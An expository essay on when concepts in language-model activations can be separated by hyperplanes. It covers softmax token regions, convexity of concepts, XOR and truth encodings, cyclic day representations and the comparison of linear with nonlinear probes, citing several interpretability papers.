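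The activations that occur may still be separable when the regions are not. If a model represents each of two features as exactly 0 or 1, the only possible points are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 then separates "both features" from the rest, and x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 separates "at least one feature" from the rest. The failures above come from points between and beyond these four, and the model may never produce them.

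### Categories as unions of token regions

Ma and Wolfinger use token regions to define concepts. For them, a concept such as "dog" is the region of a single token, and a category such as "pet" is the union of the regions of its tokens. They describe the regions with Laguerre geometry, which measures the distance from a point to a sphere instead of to its centre. Each token gets a centre c_t = u_t/2 and a weight ν_t = b_t + ‖u_t‖²/4, which plays the role of a squared radius. The Laguerre distance from x to the token is then

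‖x − c_t‖² − ν_t = ‖x‖² − (u_t·x + b_t).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest Laguerre distance has the largest logit. If all the weights are equal, the rule picks the nearest centre. The weights generally differ because output vectors have different lengths.

Ma and Wolfinger apply the hyperplane separation theorem to conclude that any two tokens' regions are linearly separable. For two categories, they ask for a vector v, a threshold α and a margin ε > 0 such that v·x ≤ α − ε throughout the first category and v·x ≥ α + ε throughout the second. Farkas' lemma turns this into a linear program. For every token m in the first category, there must be nonnegative weights λ_j on the other tokens with

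Σ λ_j(u_j − u_m) = v and Σ λ_j(b_m − b_j) ≤ α − ε,

and for every token n in the second, nonnegative weights μ_j with

Σ μ_j(u_j − u_n) = −v and Σ μ_j(b_n − b_j) ≤ −α − ε.

Without output biases, the left-hand sides of both inequalities are zero, so they become 0 ≤ α − ε and 0 ≤ −α − ε. Adding them gives ε ≤ 0, but ε must be positive. So no two categories meet the criterion, and neither do two single tokens, although a hyperplane strictly separates the two tokens' regions. This is because the regions are cones that all reach the origin, so no two are a positive distance apart.

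The remedy is to drop the margin by setting ε and α to zero and requiring only that v be nonzero. The linear program then tests whether the hyperplane v·x = 0 weakly separates the two categories. Because the regions are open, any hyperplane that weakly separates them also strictly separates them. Biases can make the original criterion satisfiable. For example, with d = 1, output vectors −1, 0 and 1, and biases 0, 1 and 0, the middle token has the highest logit between −1 and 1, which leaves a gap of width 2 between the regions of the other two tokens. Neighbouring regions never satisfy the original criterion, even with biases.

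"Animal" against "plant" is more likely to pass the corrected test than "animal" against every other token, because the regions of thousands of unrelated tokens can lie between animals and plants. Animal and non-animal tokens together fill the whole space apart from ties, so the boundary between them would have to be a single hyperplane. For every animal token that borders a non-animal token, the difference between their output vectors would then have to point in the same direction.

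For real categories, Ma and Wolfinger fitted linear probes to one vector per token as a substitute for running the linear program. They took words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept those that form a single token. For Microsoft's Phi-2, this gave 93 words for animals, 48 for plants, 498 for cognition and 1,302 for events. They compared their own representation with two others and repeated each test 500 times with random samples. The table shows the mean error rate, followed in brackets by the rate after they shuffled the words between the two categories.

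| Vector for each token | Phi-2, animal–plant | Phi-2, event–cognition | Gemma-2-2B, animal–plant | Gemma-2-2B, event–cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguerre representation | 0.111 (0.481) | 0.180 (0.500) | 0.108 (0.497) | 0.206 (0.490) |
| whitened output vector | 0.121 (0.500) | 0.213 (0.499) | 0.087 (0.496) | 0.218 (0.500) |
| final hidden vector | 0.145 (0.491) | 0.192 (0.499) | 0.148 (0.499) | 0.226 (0.499) |

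The shuffled error rates are close to 0.5, the rate for guessing, so the probes detect something about meaning. The differences between the representations are less convincing. On animals and plants in Phi-2, the Laguerre representation does better than whitened output vectors, but the standard deviation across runs is about 0.05, several times the difference between them. In Gemma-2-2B, whitened output vectors do better.

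There is also an algebraic reason to expect little difference. In the standard construction, the Laguerre representation is a "lifted point" made up of the centre c_t and an extra coordinate, ‖c_t‖² − ν_t, which equals −b_t by the formulas above. In a model without output biases, this coordinate is zero for every token, so the representation is just the output vector multiplied by 1/2. Whitening shifts the output vectors and applies an invertible linear map that makes them vary equally in all directions. Neither the scaling nor the whitening changes which samples a hyperplane can separate, so any difference between the first two rows for such a model comes from which hyperplane the fitting routine selected.

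### Tokens that can never be the top prediction

A token's region can be empty. Suppose the output layer has no biases and u_t lies in the convex hull of the other output vectors, so that u_t = Σ λ_s u_s with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Then at every activation x, the logit of t is the same weighted average of the other logits. This average cannot exceed the largest of them, so t is never the sole top prediction.

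The converse follows from applying the separation theorem to output vectors instead of activations. If u_t lies outside the convex hull of the other output vectors, some hyperplane separates it from them and has a normal vector w with w·u_t > w·u_s for every other token s. The activation x = w therefore makes t the top prediction. Brody and colleagues use the same argument in their result about attention keys that can never get the highest score.

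If we add a fourth token with output vector (0.25, 0) to the example with three sectors, its region is empty, because (0.25, 0) = ½(1, 0) + ¼(−1/2, √3/2) + ¼(−1/2, −√3/2). The softmax still gives the token a positive probability, so a program that samples from the probabilities will sometimes produce it, but a program that always takes the most probable token never will.

A bias can give such a token a nonempty region. With biases, the region of t is empty exactly when some weighted average of the other output vectors equals u_t and the same average of their biases is at least b_t. If the fourth token has a bias of 0.1 and the others have none, its logit at the origin is 0.1 and the others are zero, so the origin is in its region. But normalised activations in two dimensions have length √2, and the fourth token needs a bias above 0.53 to have the largest logit anywhere on that circle. A nonempty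 region therefore does not guarantee that any text produces an activation inside it.

Without biases, tokens with short output vectors are the most at risk of having an empty region. If the convex hull of the other output vectors contains a ball around the origin, every token whose output vector lies inside that ball has an empty region. If all output vectors were distinct and had the same length, no token would have an empty region, because a point on a sphere never lies in the convex hull of other points on that sphere.

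In high dimensions, an output vector is less likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi on how many random vectors it takes before their hull is likely to contain another one. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma-2B, it takes around 2^1024/2048, or 10^305. Vocabularies have at most a few hundred thousand tokens. But the theorem assumes vectors drawn at random from the same distribution, and training can leave some output vectors much shorter than others. For a particular model, the linear program can determine whether each token's vector lies inside the hull of the others.

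Ma and Wolfinger's measure of hierarchy also depends on where a token's output vector lies relative to the regions. Token j dominates token k if ν_j − ν_k − ‖c_j − c_k‖² is positive, and they conclude that the region of j then contains the region of k. This is impossible for nonempty regions, because the regions of different tokens are disjoint. A positive score shows only that j has the higher logit at c_k, the one point where their proof compares the two tokens. The score still carries some information about meaning. After subtracting the average score for random tokens, they used it in Phi-2 to decide whether words belong under "animal", "plant", "event" or "cognition", with accuracies between 59% and 88%, against about 51% for random choices.

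### Polytopes of output vectors

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of separation, between the output vectors of words that have an attribute and those of words that lack it. Suppose a vector ℓ represents "animal" in the sense that adding any positive multiple αℓ to an activation makes an animal word more likely as the next token, but does not change the relative probabilities of *dog* and *cat*, or of *table* and *chair*. If the output layer has no biases, the log probability ratio of two tokens y and y′ is (u_y − u_y′)·x, where x is the activation and u_y and u_y′ are the tokens' output vectors. Adding αℓ to x therefore changes this log ratio by αℓ·(u_y − u_y′), which must be zero for any two animal words and for any two non-animal words.

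The dot product ℓ·u_y therefore has one value for all animal words and a lower value for all other words. The output vectors lie on two parallel hyperplanes, and the gap between them separates animal words from the rest. Park and colleagues whiten the vectors and choose the origin so that the lower value is zero. The higher value then gives the concept a magnitude as well as a direction, so each attribute has its own vector.

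Park and colleagues use these vectors to represent a concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as a polytope, the convex hull of the vectors for its values. They prove that this polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if activations can produce every probability distribution over the values. They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that the geometry matched the theory.

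Golechha and colleagues object that random concepts show the same structure. They made up five categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each, ran Park and colleagues' code on them, and again found simplices. Animal categories also formed polytopes when the output vectors were random numbers from an untrained model. This is because k points in general position in d dimensions form a simplex whenever k is at most d + 1. For example, four vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, regardless of which concepts they represent.

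Kiho Park replied, agreeing that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and describing new experiments. These concern a separate claim, that the vectors of a category and its subcategories are orthogonal in certain ways. When the researchers estimated the vectors from separate sets of words, this orthogonality remained for real categories but not for shuffled ones. Park also said that the contribution regarding simplices is giving the vectors a magnitude, and that the polytopes follow from this.

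The shape of the polytope is therefore no evidence about meaning. The prediction that word vectors lie on two parallel hyperplanes is much stronger, since random vectors for words outside the sample used to find ℓ would not line up this way. Park reports that the word vectors are slightly dispersed, though in theory they should sit exactly at the corners of the simplex. Ma and Wolfinger's probes on whitened output vectors misclassified 9% to 12% of words for animals and plants, and about 22% for events and cognition. These errors do not refute the theory, because a fitted probe can miss a separating hyperplane that exists, but they show that the output vectors do not fall neatly onto two planes that a probe can easily find.

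### Natural concepts as convex regions

Softmax regions are convex by construction. Gärdenfors's thesis that natural concepts are convex was originally about human thought. In his theory of conceptual spaces, people sort information into domains such as colour, size and shape, each with its own geometry in which nearby points represent similar things. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) call convexity a remarkably regular property of perceptual categories such as colours, tastes and vowels.

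One argument for the thesis is that convex categories are easier to learn, since someone who has seen two shades of red can infer that the shades between them are also red. Another comes from prototype theory, which holds that people classify things by their similarity to typical examples. If each category has one prototype and every point belongs to the nearest, the categories are convex, because the points closer to one prototype than to another form a half-space and each category is an intersection of these half-spaces. Similarly, a model's top-scoring token is the one whose output vector is nearest to the activation, if the output vectors have equal length and there are no biases.

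If natural concepts are convex, the hyperplane separation theorem guarantees at least weak separation between any two that are disjoint. It does not guarantee separation between one concept and everything else. For example, a region for "orange" that lies between red and yellow has other colours on both sides.

Tětková and colleagues measured how convex a neural network's classes are in layers before the last, where no theorem guarantees convexity. They defined each class by the model's predictions instead of the correct labels. For models that had not yet learned the classes, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen network to supply the predictions.

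To compute their Euclidean score, they take two inputs that the model assigns to the same class, record the activations at some layer, and place ten evenly spaced points on the line segment between them. They feed each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of these points that the network assigns to that class, averaged over many pairs of inputs.

The graph score allows for classes that lie along a curved surface. The researchers link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path along these links between two activations of the same class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to that class. It is 1 if the two activations are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them. With random labels and C classes, the score is about 1/C.

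The tests covered models in five domains. Each model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the labelled classes, and recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises afterwards. The last column shows how much of the variation in recall between classes is explained by a straight-line fit to the graph score from before fine-tuning. Its figures come from the supplement to the paper's 2025 version in *Nature Communications*.

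| Domain | Model | Classes | Variation in recall explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 7% |
| wrist movements | ResNet-V2 | 4 | 69% |
| spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 1% |
| newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 12% |
| blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 18% |

Convexity scores were well above the random baseline in every domain, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For wrist movements, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last, as the theorem requires. In the text model before fine-tuning, the graph score stayed roughly constant through the network, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half. Photographs had the lowest scores, which Tětková and colleagues attribute partly to the large number of classes. The graph score stayed below 100% even in the last layer, because a convex region can contain separate clusters whose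 nearest neighbours belong to other classes.

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity before fine-tuning predicts recall afterwards. Across all domains, the correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. The journal supplement reports 0.265 for the graph score over the 1,000 photograph classes. These correlations are positive but weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and the one high figure in the table is based on four classes. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, therefore overstates the strength of the relationship when it says "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn". *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on vision transformers, found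 that convexity also correlates with how closely the models match human behaviour.

A high convexity score does not guarantee that a linear probe can separate two classes. For example, two classes could share a square of side 2, with one filling a horizontal strip of height 0.02 across the middle and the other filling the rest. The strip is convex, so it scores 100%. The other class scores above 98%, because a segment that crosses the strip usually spends very little of its length there. No line separates the two classes, because the second lies on both sides of the strip. In the middle layers of a network, concepts can be far from convex, so even a score this high is not assured.

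## Concepts whose activations no hyperplane separates

A linear probe can separate a concept perfectly even if the activations with the concept form a non-convex set. Suppose these activations fill the ring between radius 1 and radius 2 around the origin of the plane. If every activation without the concept has x₁ > 3, the line x₁ = 2.5 separates the two sets. The line also separates the ring's convex hull, the full disc of radius 2, from the activations without the concept. But if some activations without the concept lie in the hole, no line separates the two sets, because the hole is part of the ring's convex hull. For finite samples, separation fails exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets meet. This happens when one set surrounds the other, or when each has points between the points of the other.

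*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer separates any two of these classes with a hyperplane. The concept "stripes" covers tigers and zebras. If the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no line separates the striped animals from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that there is no reason to expect training to separate such concepts, because the model never receives labels for them.

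In three or more dimensions, four cluster centres usually form a tetrahedron, and a hyperplane can separate any two of its corners from the other two. A hyperplane therefore separates "stripes" unless the tetrahedron is flat compared with the width of the clusters. Some other concepts have no separating hyperplane in any number of dimensions.

### Matching and parity

Whether "The capital of France is Paris" is true depends on how the country and the city fit together. Suppose that a model's activation for a statement with subject x and attribute y is a sum p(x) + q(y), where p(x) is a vector that depends only on the subject and q(y) one that depends only on the attribute. Then

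½[p(France) + q(Paris)] + ½[p(Italy) + q(Rome)] = ½[p(France) + q(Rome)] + ½[p(Italy) + q(Paris)].

The left side of the equation is the average of two true statements' activations, and the right side is the average of two false ones. The same point therefore lies in both convex hulls, so no hyperplane separates true from false. The equation extends the exclusive-or example to any vectors p and q, so a wider model does not make the statements separable as long as its activations remain sums of this kind.

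With N countries and N capitals, the average activation of the true statements equals the average of all the false ones, because every country and every capital appears equally often in both. A difference-of-means probe therefore gets w = 0. Other probes have a limit too. Each pair of countries gives a group of four statements like the one above, and any hyperplane misclassifies at least one statement in each group. Every true statement belongs to N − 1 groups and every false statement to exactly one. Adding up the errors over all N(N − 1)/2 groups gives

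(error rate on true statements) + (error rate on false statements) ≥ ½.

So no linear probe exceeds 75% accuracy when true and false statements count equally.

No hyperplane separates parity either, for the same reason. Suppose a model adds up one contribution for each of n yes-or-no features, and the concept is "an odd number of them are present". If n is at least 2, each feature is present in half of the odd combinations and half of the even ones, so the average activation is the same for both. If the n contributions are linearly independent, the same activations do allow a perfect probe for "at least three features are present", because some w makes w·x equal to the number of features present plus a constant, and the probe can apply a threshold to that value.

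When its attention weights are fixed, an attention layer outputs a sum of vectors that each come from one token. A hyperplane can separate cases where the tokens match from cases where they don't only after a nonlinear step.

### True and false statements before and after normalisation

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues prove in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that normalisation can be that step. They study a small transformer that reads sequences x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Each subject x has one correct attribute g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. Information about whether y is correct therefore helps the model predict y′. With many attributes, this information lowers the average loss by −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), the entropy of the truth label.

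The model has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to every position so far, followed by the normalisation v ↦ v/‖v‖. Each token z has an input vector e_z and an output vector u_z, and each position t has a vector p_t. All of these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Training changes only a matrix W, which attention applies to the vectors it averages. Ravfogel and colleagues observed that W comes to satisfy

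W e_x = −α₁e_x + β₁u_g(x) for subjects, and W e_y = α₂e_x(y) − β₂u_y for attributes,

where x(y) is the subject to which y belongs and the coefficients are positive. The subject contributes a prediction of its attribute, and the attribute subtracts itself from that prediction. In a true statement, x(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the sum of the two contributions is only (α₂ − α₁)e_x + (β₁ − β₂)u_y. In a false statement, nothing cancels.

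By the theorem, no hyperplane separates true statements from false ones in the activation at y without normalisation, but one exists with normalisation if 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero.

The negative half follows from the matching argument. Because the attention weights are fixed, the activation before normalisation is a vector that depends only on x plus a vector that depends only on y. This is true for every matrix W, so training cannot produce a separating hyperplane before normalisation.

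Before normalisation, every activation v at y has a coordinate of exactly 1 along the position vector p₂. Normalisation divides v by its length, so this coordinate becomes 1/‖v‖. False statements have longer activations because of the terms that did not cancel, so their coordinate ends up smaller. A hyperplane perpendicular to p₂ therefore separates the normalised activations of true statements from those of false ones.

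If α₁ = α₂ = α and β₁ = β₂ = β, and the position vectors' own contributions cancel, the theorem gives a margin of at least

(1/(2√2)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²)).

The proof's length calculation omits the attention weight of ½. With that weight, the squared length is 2 for true statements and 2 + (α² + β²)/2 for false ones, so α² + β² in the formula should be (α² + β²)/4. For α = β = 1, the correction lowers the margin from 0.149 to 0.065. The hyperplane exists with or without the correction, and its margin approaches 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, as the coefficients grow.

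Ravfogel and colleagues then trained the token vectors and attention weights as well, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and d = 256. At ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, and quite suddenly. As in the theorem, a linear classifier did no better than guessing on activations from before the normalisation step and succeeded on those from after it. The paper also reports that the true class had the larger variance before normalisation, contrary to the theorem's prediction that true activations are shorter. If the activations share a constant coordinate, a consistent difference in length in either direction would let normalisation create a separating hyperplane.

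Small transformers with feed-forward networks went through the same two phases when trained on factual sentences from the CounterFact dataset. By the end of training, the last layer's activations were almost perfectly separable.

In Meta's Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier distinguished true from false statements about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. This suggests the activations are not simple sums, although the 75% limit does not strictly apply because the dataset lacks some combinations of person and language. The separating direction also affected the model's answers. Adding a multiple of the difference between the true and false means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading false sentences.

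The evidence that normalisation is responsible in large models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, to tell whether the statements in a prompt were true. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.38 before the model was trained to 0.83 at the end of its training, but they found no sign that normalisation caused the separability. Separability increased gradually over many layers, and feed-forward networks, which are also nonlinear, could also have produced it.

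### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction to represent them. It used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection, and grouped vectors that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups showed the days of the week arranged around a circle in calendar order, and others showed the months in the same way.

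A line cuts a circle into two arcs. If the seven days are evenly spaced points on a circle, a line therefore separates a group of days from the others exactly when the days in the group are neighbours. Saturday and Sunday have a separating line. Monday, Wednesday and Friday do not, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the one from Tuesday to Thursday:

0.31 Monday + 0.69 Wednesday = 0.69 Tuesday + 0.31 Thursday,

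where each name stands for that day's point and the weights are rounded. Leaving out the empty group and the full week, there are 126 possible groups of days, and a line can separate only 42 of them from the remaining days.

Even when no line separates the projected points in the plane, a hyperplane may still separate the activations in the full space. If P is the matrix that projects activations onto the plane, and w·(Px) + b separates the projected points, then (Pᵀw)·x + b separates the original activations with the same scores. Activations that are separable after projection were therefore separable before it, but projection can also make separable activations overlap. Overlapping hulls in a two-dimensional plot therefore don't show whether a separating hyperplane exists in the full space.

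Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to expect more than a circle. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them. From this symmetry they derived the coordinates of word vectors for a cyclic concept, up to a common scale and in a suitable basis:

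(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, a₃cos 3θ, a₃sin 3θ, …),

where θ is the word's position in the cycle as an angle. The first two coordinates form the circle, and the others add faster oscillations. The prediction matched the months in both word embeddings and language models.

If the days of the week follow the same pattern, one of the faster oscillations separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Measuring θ from Wednesday, cos 3θ takes these values:

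| Day | cos 3θ |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1.00 |
| Monday, Friday | 0.62 |
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.22 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.2 separates the group, with a gap of about 0.85a₃. In fact, if a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all nonzero, the seven points form a simplex in six dimensions, so some hyperplane separates any group of days from the rest. The gap depends on how quickly the amplitudes decrease. When the association between words decays exponentially with the time between them, Karkada and colleagues obtain

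aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

for a cycle with many points, where σ sets the rate of decay. By this formula, a₃ is always more than a third of a₁, so the extra coordinates are not negligible.

Real activations form clouds around these seven points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, the activations for a single day typically lay 0.65 radii from their mean, while the means of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The clouds therefore overlap in the plane, and no line in it can perfectly separate even neighbouring days from the rest.

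Most of this scatter comes from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days in roughly the same way. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared. A probe cannot subtract this average because it receives the activation from only one version of the text. In the full space, it can compensate for the shift only to the extent that the shift can be predicted linearly from other coordinates.

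The space between the clusters seems largely empty. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" move a day's activation towards the previous day, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. But in Gupta and colleagues' tests, clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving activations up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

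Doubt about the day, by contrast, moved the activation towards the centre of the circle. For prompts that split the confidence evenly between two days, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for prompts that named one day with full confidence. On an ideal circle, the hull of the other six days reaches 62% of the radius in the direction of the missing day. An activation at 73% to 79% of the radius in that direction would still be outside the hull, but by a much smaller margin.

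The circle may also be absent from the layers where the model does arithmetic with days. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B solves these tasks with ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to a circular form in late layers. A group of days that cannot be separated at one layer may therefore be separable at another.

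### Concepts encoded by distance

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* represents a concept with several values by a flat subspace that need not pass through the origin, instead of a single direction. If activations with a concept lie close to such a subspace, and activations without it lie on all sides of the subspace, no hyperplane separates the two sets. The same is true if activations with the concept lie close to a point and the rest lie in a shell around them.

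A small text classifier, designed as a puzzle for students of AI safety, contains a concept that no hyperplane separates. The classifier detects eight properties of a text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food. In a hidden layer with d = 64, linear probes for seven of the properties had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487, no better than chance, while a small neural network reached 0.987.

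The classifier stores "country" mostly along the same direction as "food". The sign of the projection onto this direction indicates food. A projection near zero indicates a country, and a projection far from zero on either side indicates none. As a simplified version, suppose the projection takes four values:

| Text mentions | Projection |
|---|---|
| neither | −3 |
| a country only | −1 |
| both | 1 |
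| food only | 3 |

A threshold of 0 on the projection separates texts with food from texts without it. No threshold separates the texts with a country, at −1 and 1, from the others, at −3 and 3, because both pairs average 0. Squaring the projection gives 1 for texts with a country and 9 for the others, so a threshold on the square separates them. In the actual classifier, the squared projection onto the food direction had an AUROC of 0.976 for "country".

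The designers of the puzzle chose this classifier for its unusual encoding, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such encodings. But training against a linear probe can produce them. A second classifier was trained to detect the same properties while preventing a linear probe from reading "country" in two coordinates reserved for that property. It placed the texts with a country in two clumps, with the other texts between them. On this arrangement, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and a nonlinear probe had 0.974.

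Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation, have learned to encode tokens by size through ordinary training. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence and found that some store the token at each position with a particular order of magnitude instead of in a separate direction. Suppose a network stores two tokens, each +1 or −1, as s₁ + 0.1s₂. The four possible activations are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A threshold of 0 separates the two values of s₁, but no threshold separates those of s₂, because s₂ is +1 at −0.9 and 1.1 and −1 at −1.1 and 0.9.

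### How a layer changes separability

A linear map plus a constant shift cannot make an inseparable concept separable. When the map keeps different activations distinct, this follows from Wei and colleagues' result. A map that merges different activations cannot create separability either, and may destroy it, by the same reasoning as for projections. Separating such a concept with a hyperplane therefore requires a nonlinear step first.

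One repair is to add a coordinate that is a nonlinear function of the others. The product x₁x₂ repairs the exclusive-or, and the squared length ‖x‖² repairs a ball inside a shell. An activation lies within distance r of a centre m exactly when

‖x‖² − 2m·x + ‖m‖² < r²,

and this inequality is linear in x and ‖x‖² together. A hyperplane in the enlarged space, with d + 1 coordinates, therefore separates the ball from everything outside it. Adding every square and every product of two coordinates gives d(d + 3)/2 coordinates, and hyperplanes in that space correspond to all quadratic boundaries in the original one. For d = 4,096, that is about 8.4 million coordinates, so fitting such a probe directly is expensive.

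A network can make the same repairs with very few neurons. The function relu(t) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two neurons compute |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t), which is enough for a concept like "country" in the puzzle. For two features with values 0 and 1, a single neuron gives the exclusive-or:

x₁ + x₂ − 2relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

This equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

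Normalisation makes concepts encoded by distance linearly separable if the activations share a constant coordinate. Suppose the concept activation is (0, 1) and the other activations are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The concept activation is the midpoint of the other two, so no line separates it from them. Dividing each activation by its length leaves (0, 1) unchanged and moves the other two to (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45). The line x₂ = 0.7 then separates the concept activation from the others. Ravfogel and colleagues' model has the same geometry, with p₂ as the constant coordinate.

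A nonlinear step can also make separable activations inseparable. Relu sends both −1 and −2 to zero, so it merges two activations that a threshold of −1.5 separates. Adding the layer's output to the residual stream does not always prevent this. If the stream holds t and the layer computes −2relu(t), the sum is t − 2relu(t) = −|t|, which is the same for t and −t.

### Exclusive-ors that language models make readable

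In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes can read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features from language models' activations. Marks had expected such combinations to be unreadable. They are natural candidates for inseparable concepts because a model has no obvious reason to compute them.

He took statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop, after layer 14. Linear probes could tell with almost perfect accuracy whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". He found similar results for every other pair of features he tried, including one based on whether a text contained the words "true" and "banana".

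The results are meaningful because Marks measured accuracy on statements outside the training set. The training set had about 2,400 statements and the activations had 5,120 coordinates, so a perfect fit to it would not be evidence. Marks also subtracted the mean activation separately from the negated and the unnegated statements, which prevents a linear probe from detecting negation. A probe could still detect the exclusive-or, so it was not relying on the direction for negation.

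These results mean that the activations were not sums of one vector for each feature. Two features give four combinations, and if their effects simply add, the four average activations form a parallelogram, whose diagonals cross. Any departure from the parallelogram's plane turns it into a tetrahedron. Suppose that three corners of a square with side 1 stay in place and the fourth rises by h out of the plane. The two diagonals are then

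h/√(4 + 2h²)

apart, which is about h/2 when h is small. A hyperplane can pass between them if the clusters around the corners are narrower than this gap. A slight interaction between two features is therefore enough to make their exclusive-or separable, but only with a small margin.

The measurements fit this account. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, the top ones included one for "not" and one for "Alice", while the exclusive-or of the two appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards.

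The interaction does not seem to be due to chance. When Marks shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, probes could still read both features, but probes for their exclusive-or reached at most 75% accuracy, which is possible even if the features do not interact.

Replies to the post suggested several explanations:

- The model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, through interference between features.
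- It may compute many combinations early because later layers could need any of them. If the four combinations form a tetrahedron, hyperplanes can read all 16 yes-or-no functions of two features. If they lie in a plane, hyperplanes can read at most 14.
- Exclusive-ors may be a by-product of other computations. One commenter found that they also become readable in networks with random weights, provided that the inputs contain each feature several times.

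The strength of the effect varies. One commenter tested a different model on product reviews, each preceded by "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for the exclusive-or of the two reached only 75%. Another commenter found that exclusive-or probes on the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only at its last layer and at one stage of training.

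The number of dimensions also limits how many exclusive-ors a model can make readable at once. With n features, there are 2ⁿ exclusive-ors, counting the trivial cases of one feature or none. A commenter used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that reading all of them from the same activations takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. With LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions, this is possible for at most 24 features. Pairs alone need far fewer dimensions. If each feature and each pair has its own orthogonal direction, n features need n(n + 1)/2 dimensions, so 5,120 are enough for 100 features and all their pairs. Marks's experiments tested pairs, so they give no reason to expect that models make exclusive-ors of many features readable.

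### Linear against nonlinear probes

Researchers often look for concepts that no hyperplane separates by training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds on new inputs, as for "country" in the puzzle, the activations contain the information in a form that the linear probe cannot use. Proving that no hyperplane separates a given sample still requires solving the linear program.

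Success on the training sample alone means even less for a nonlinear probe than for a linear one. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the hyperplane with a support vector machine that uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. The machine classifies a new activation by its weighted similarity to labelled examples, so it can recognise a concept whose activations form several clusters. They report that it describes concept sets much more accurately than a hyperplane does. But with a common kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), the machine can fit any labelling of any finite set of distinct activations.

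In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured how much of a nonlinear probe's success comes from memorisation. They trained probes at every layer of 25 models to identify a word's grammatical form, such as past tense, and its dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*. The linear probe was a regression with a penalty on large weights, and the nonlinear probe was a network with 64 hidden neurons. They also gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Their selectivity score is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

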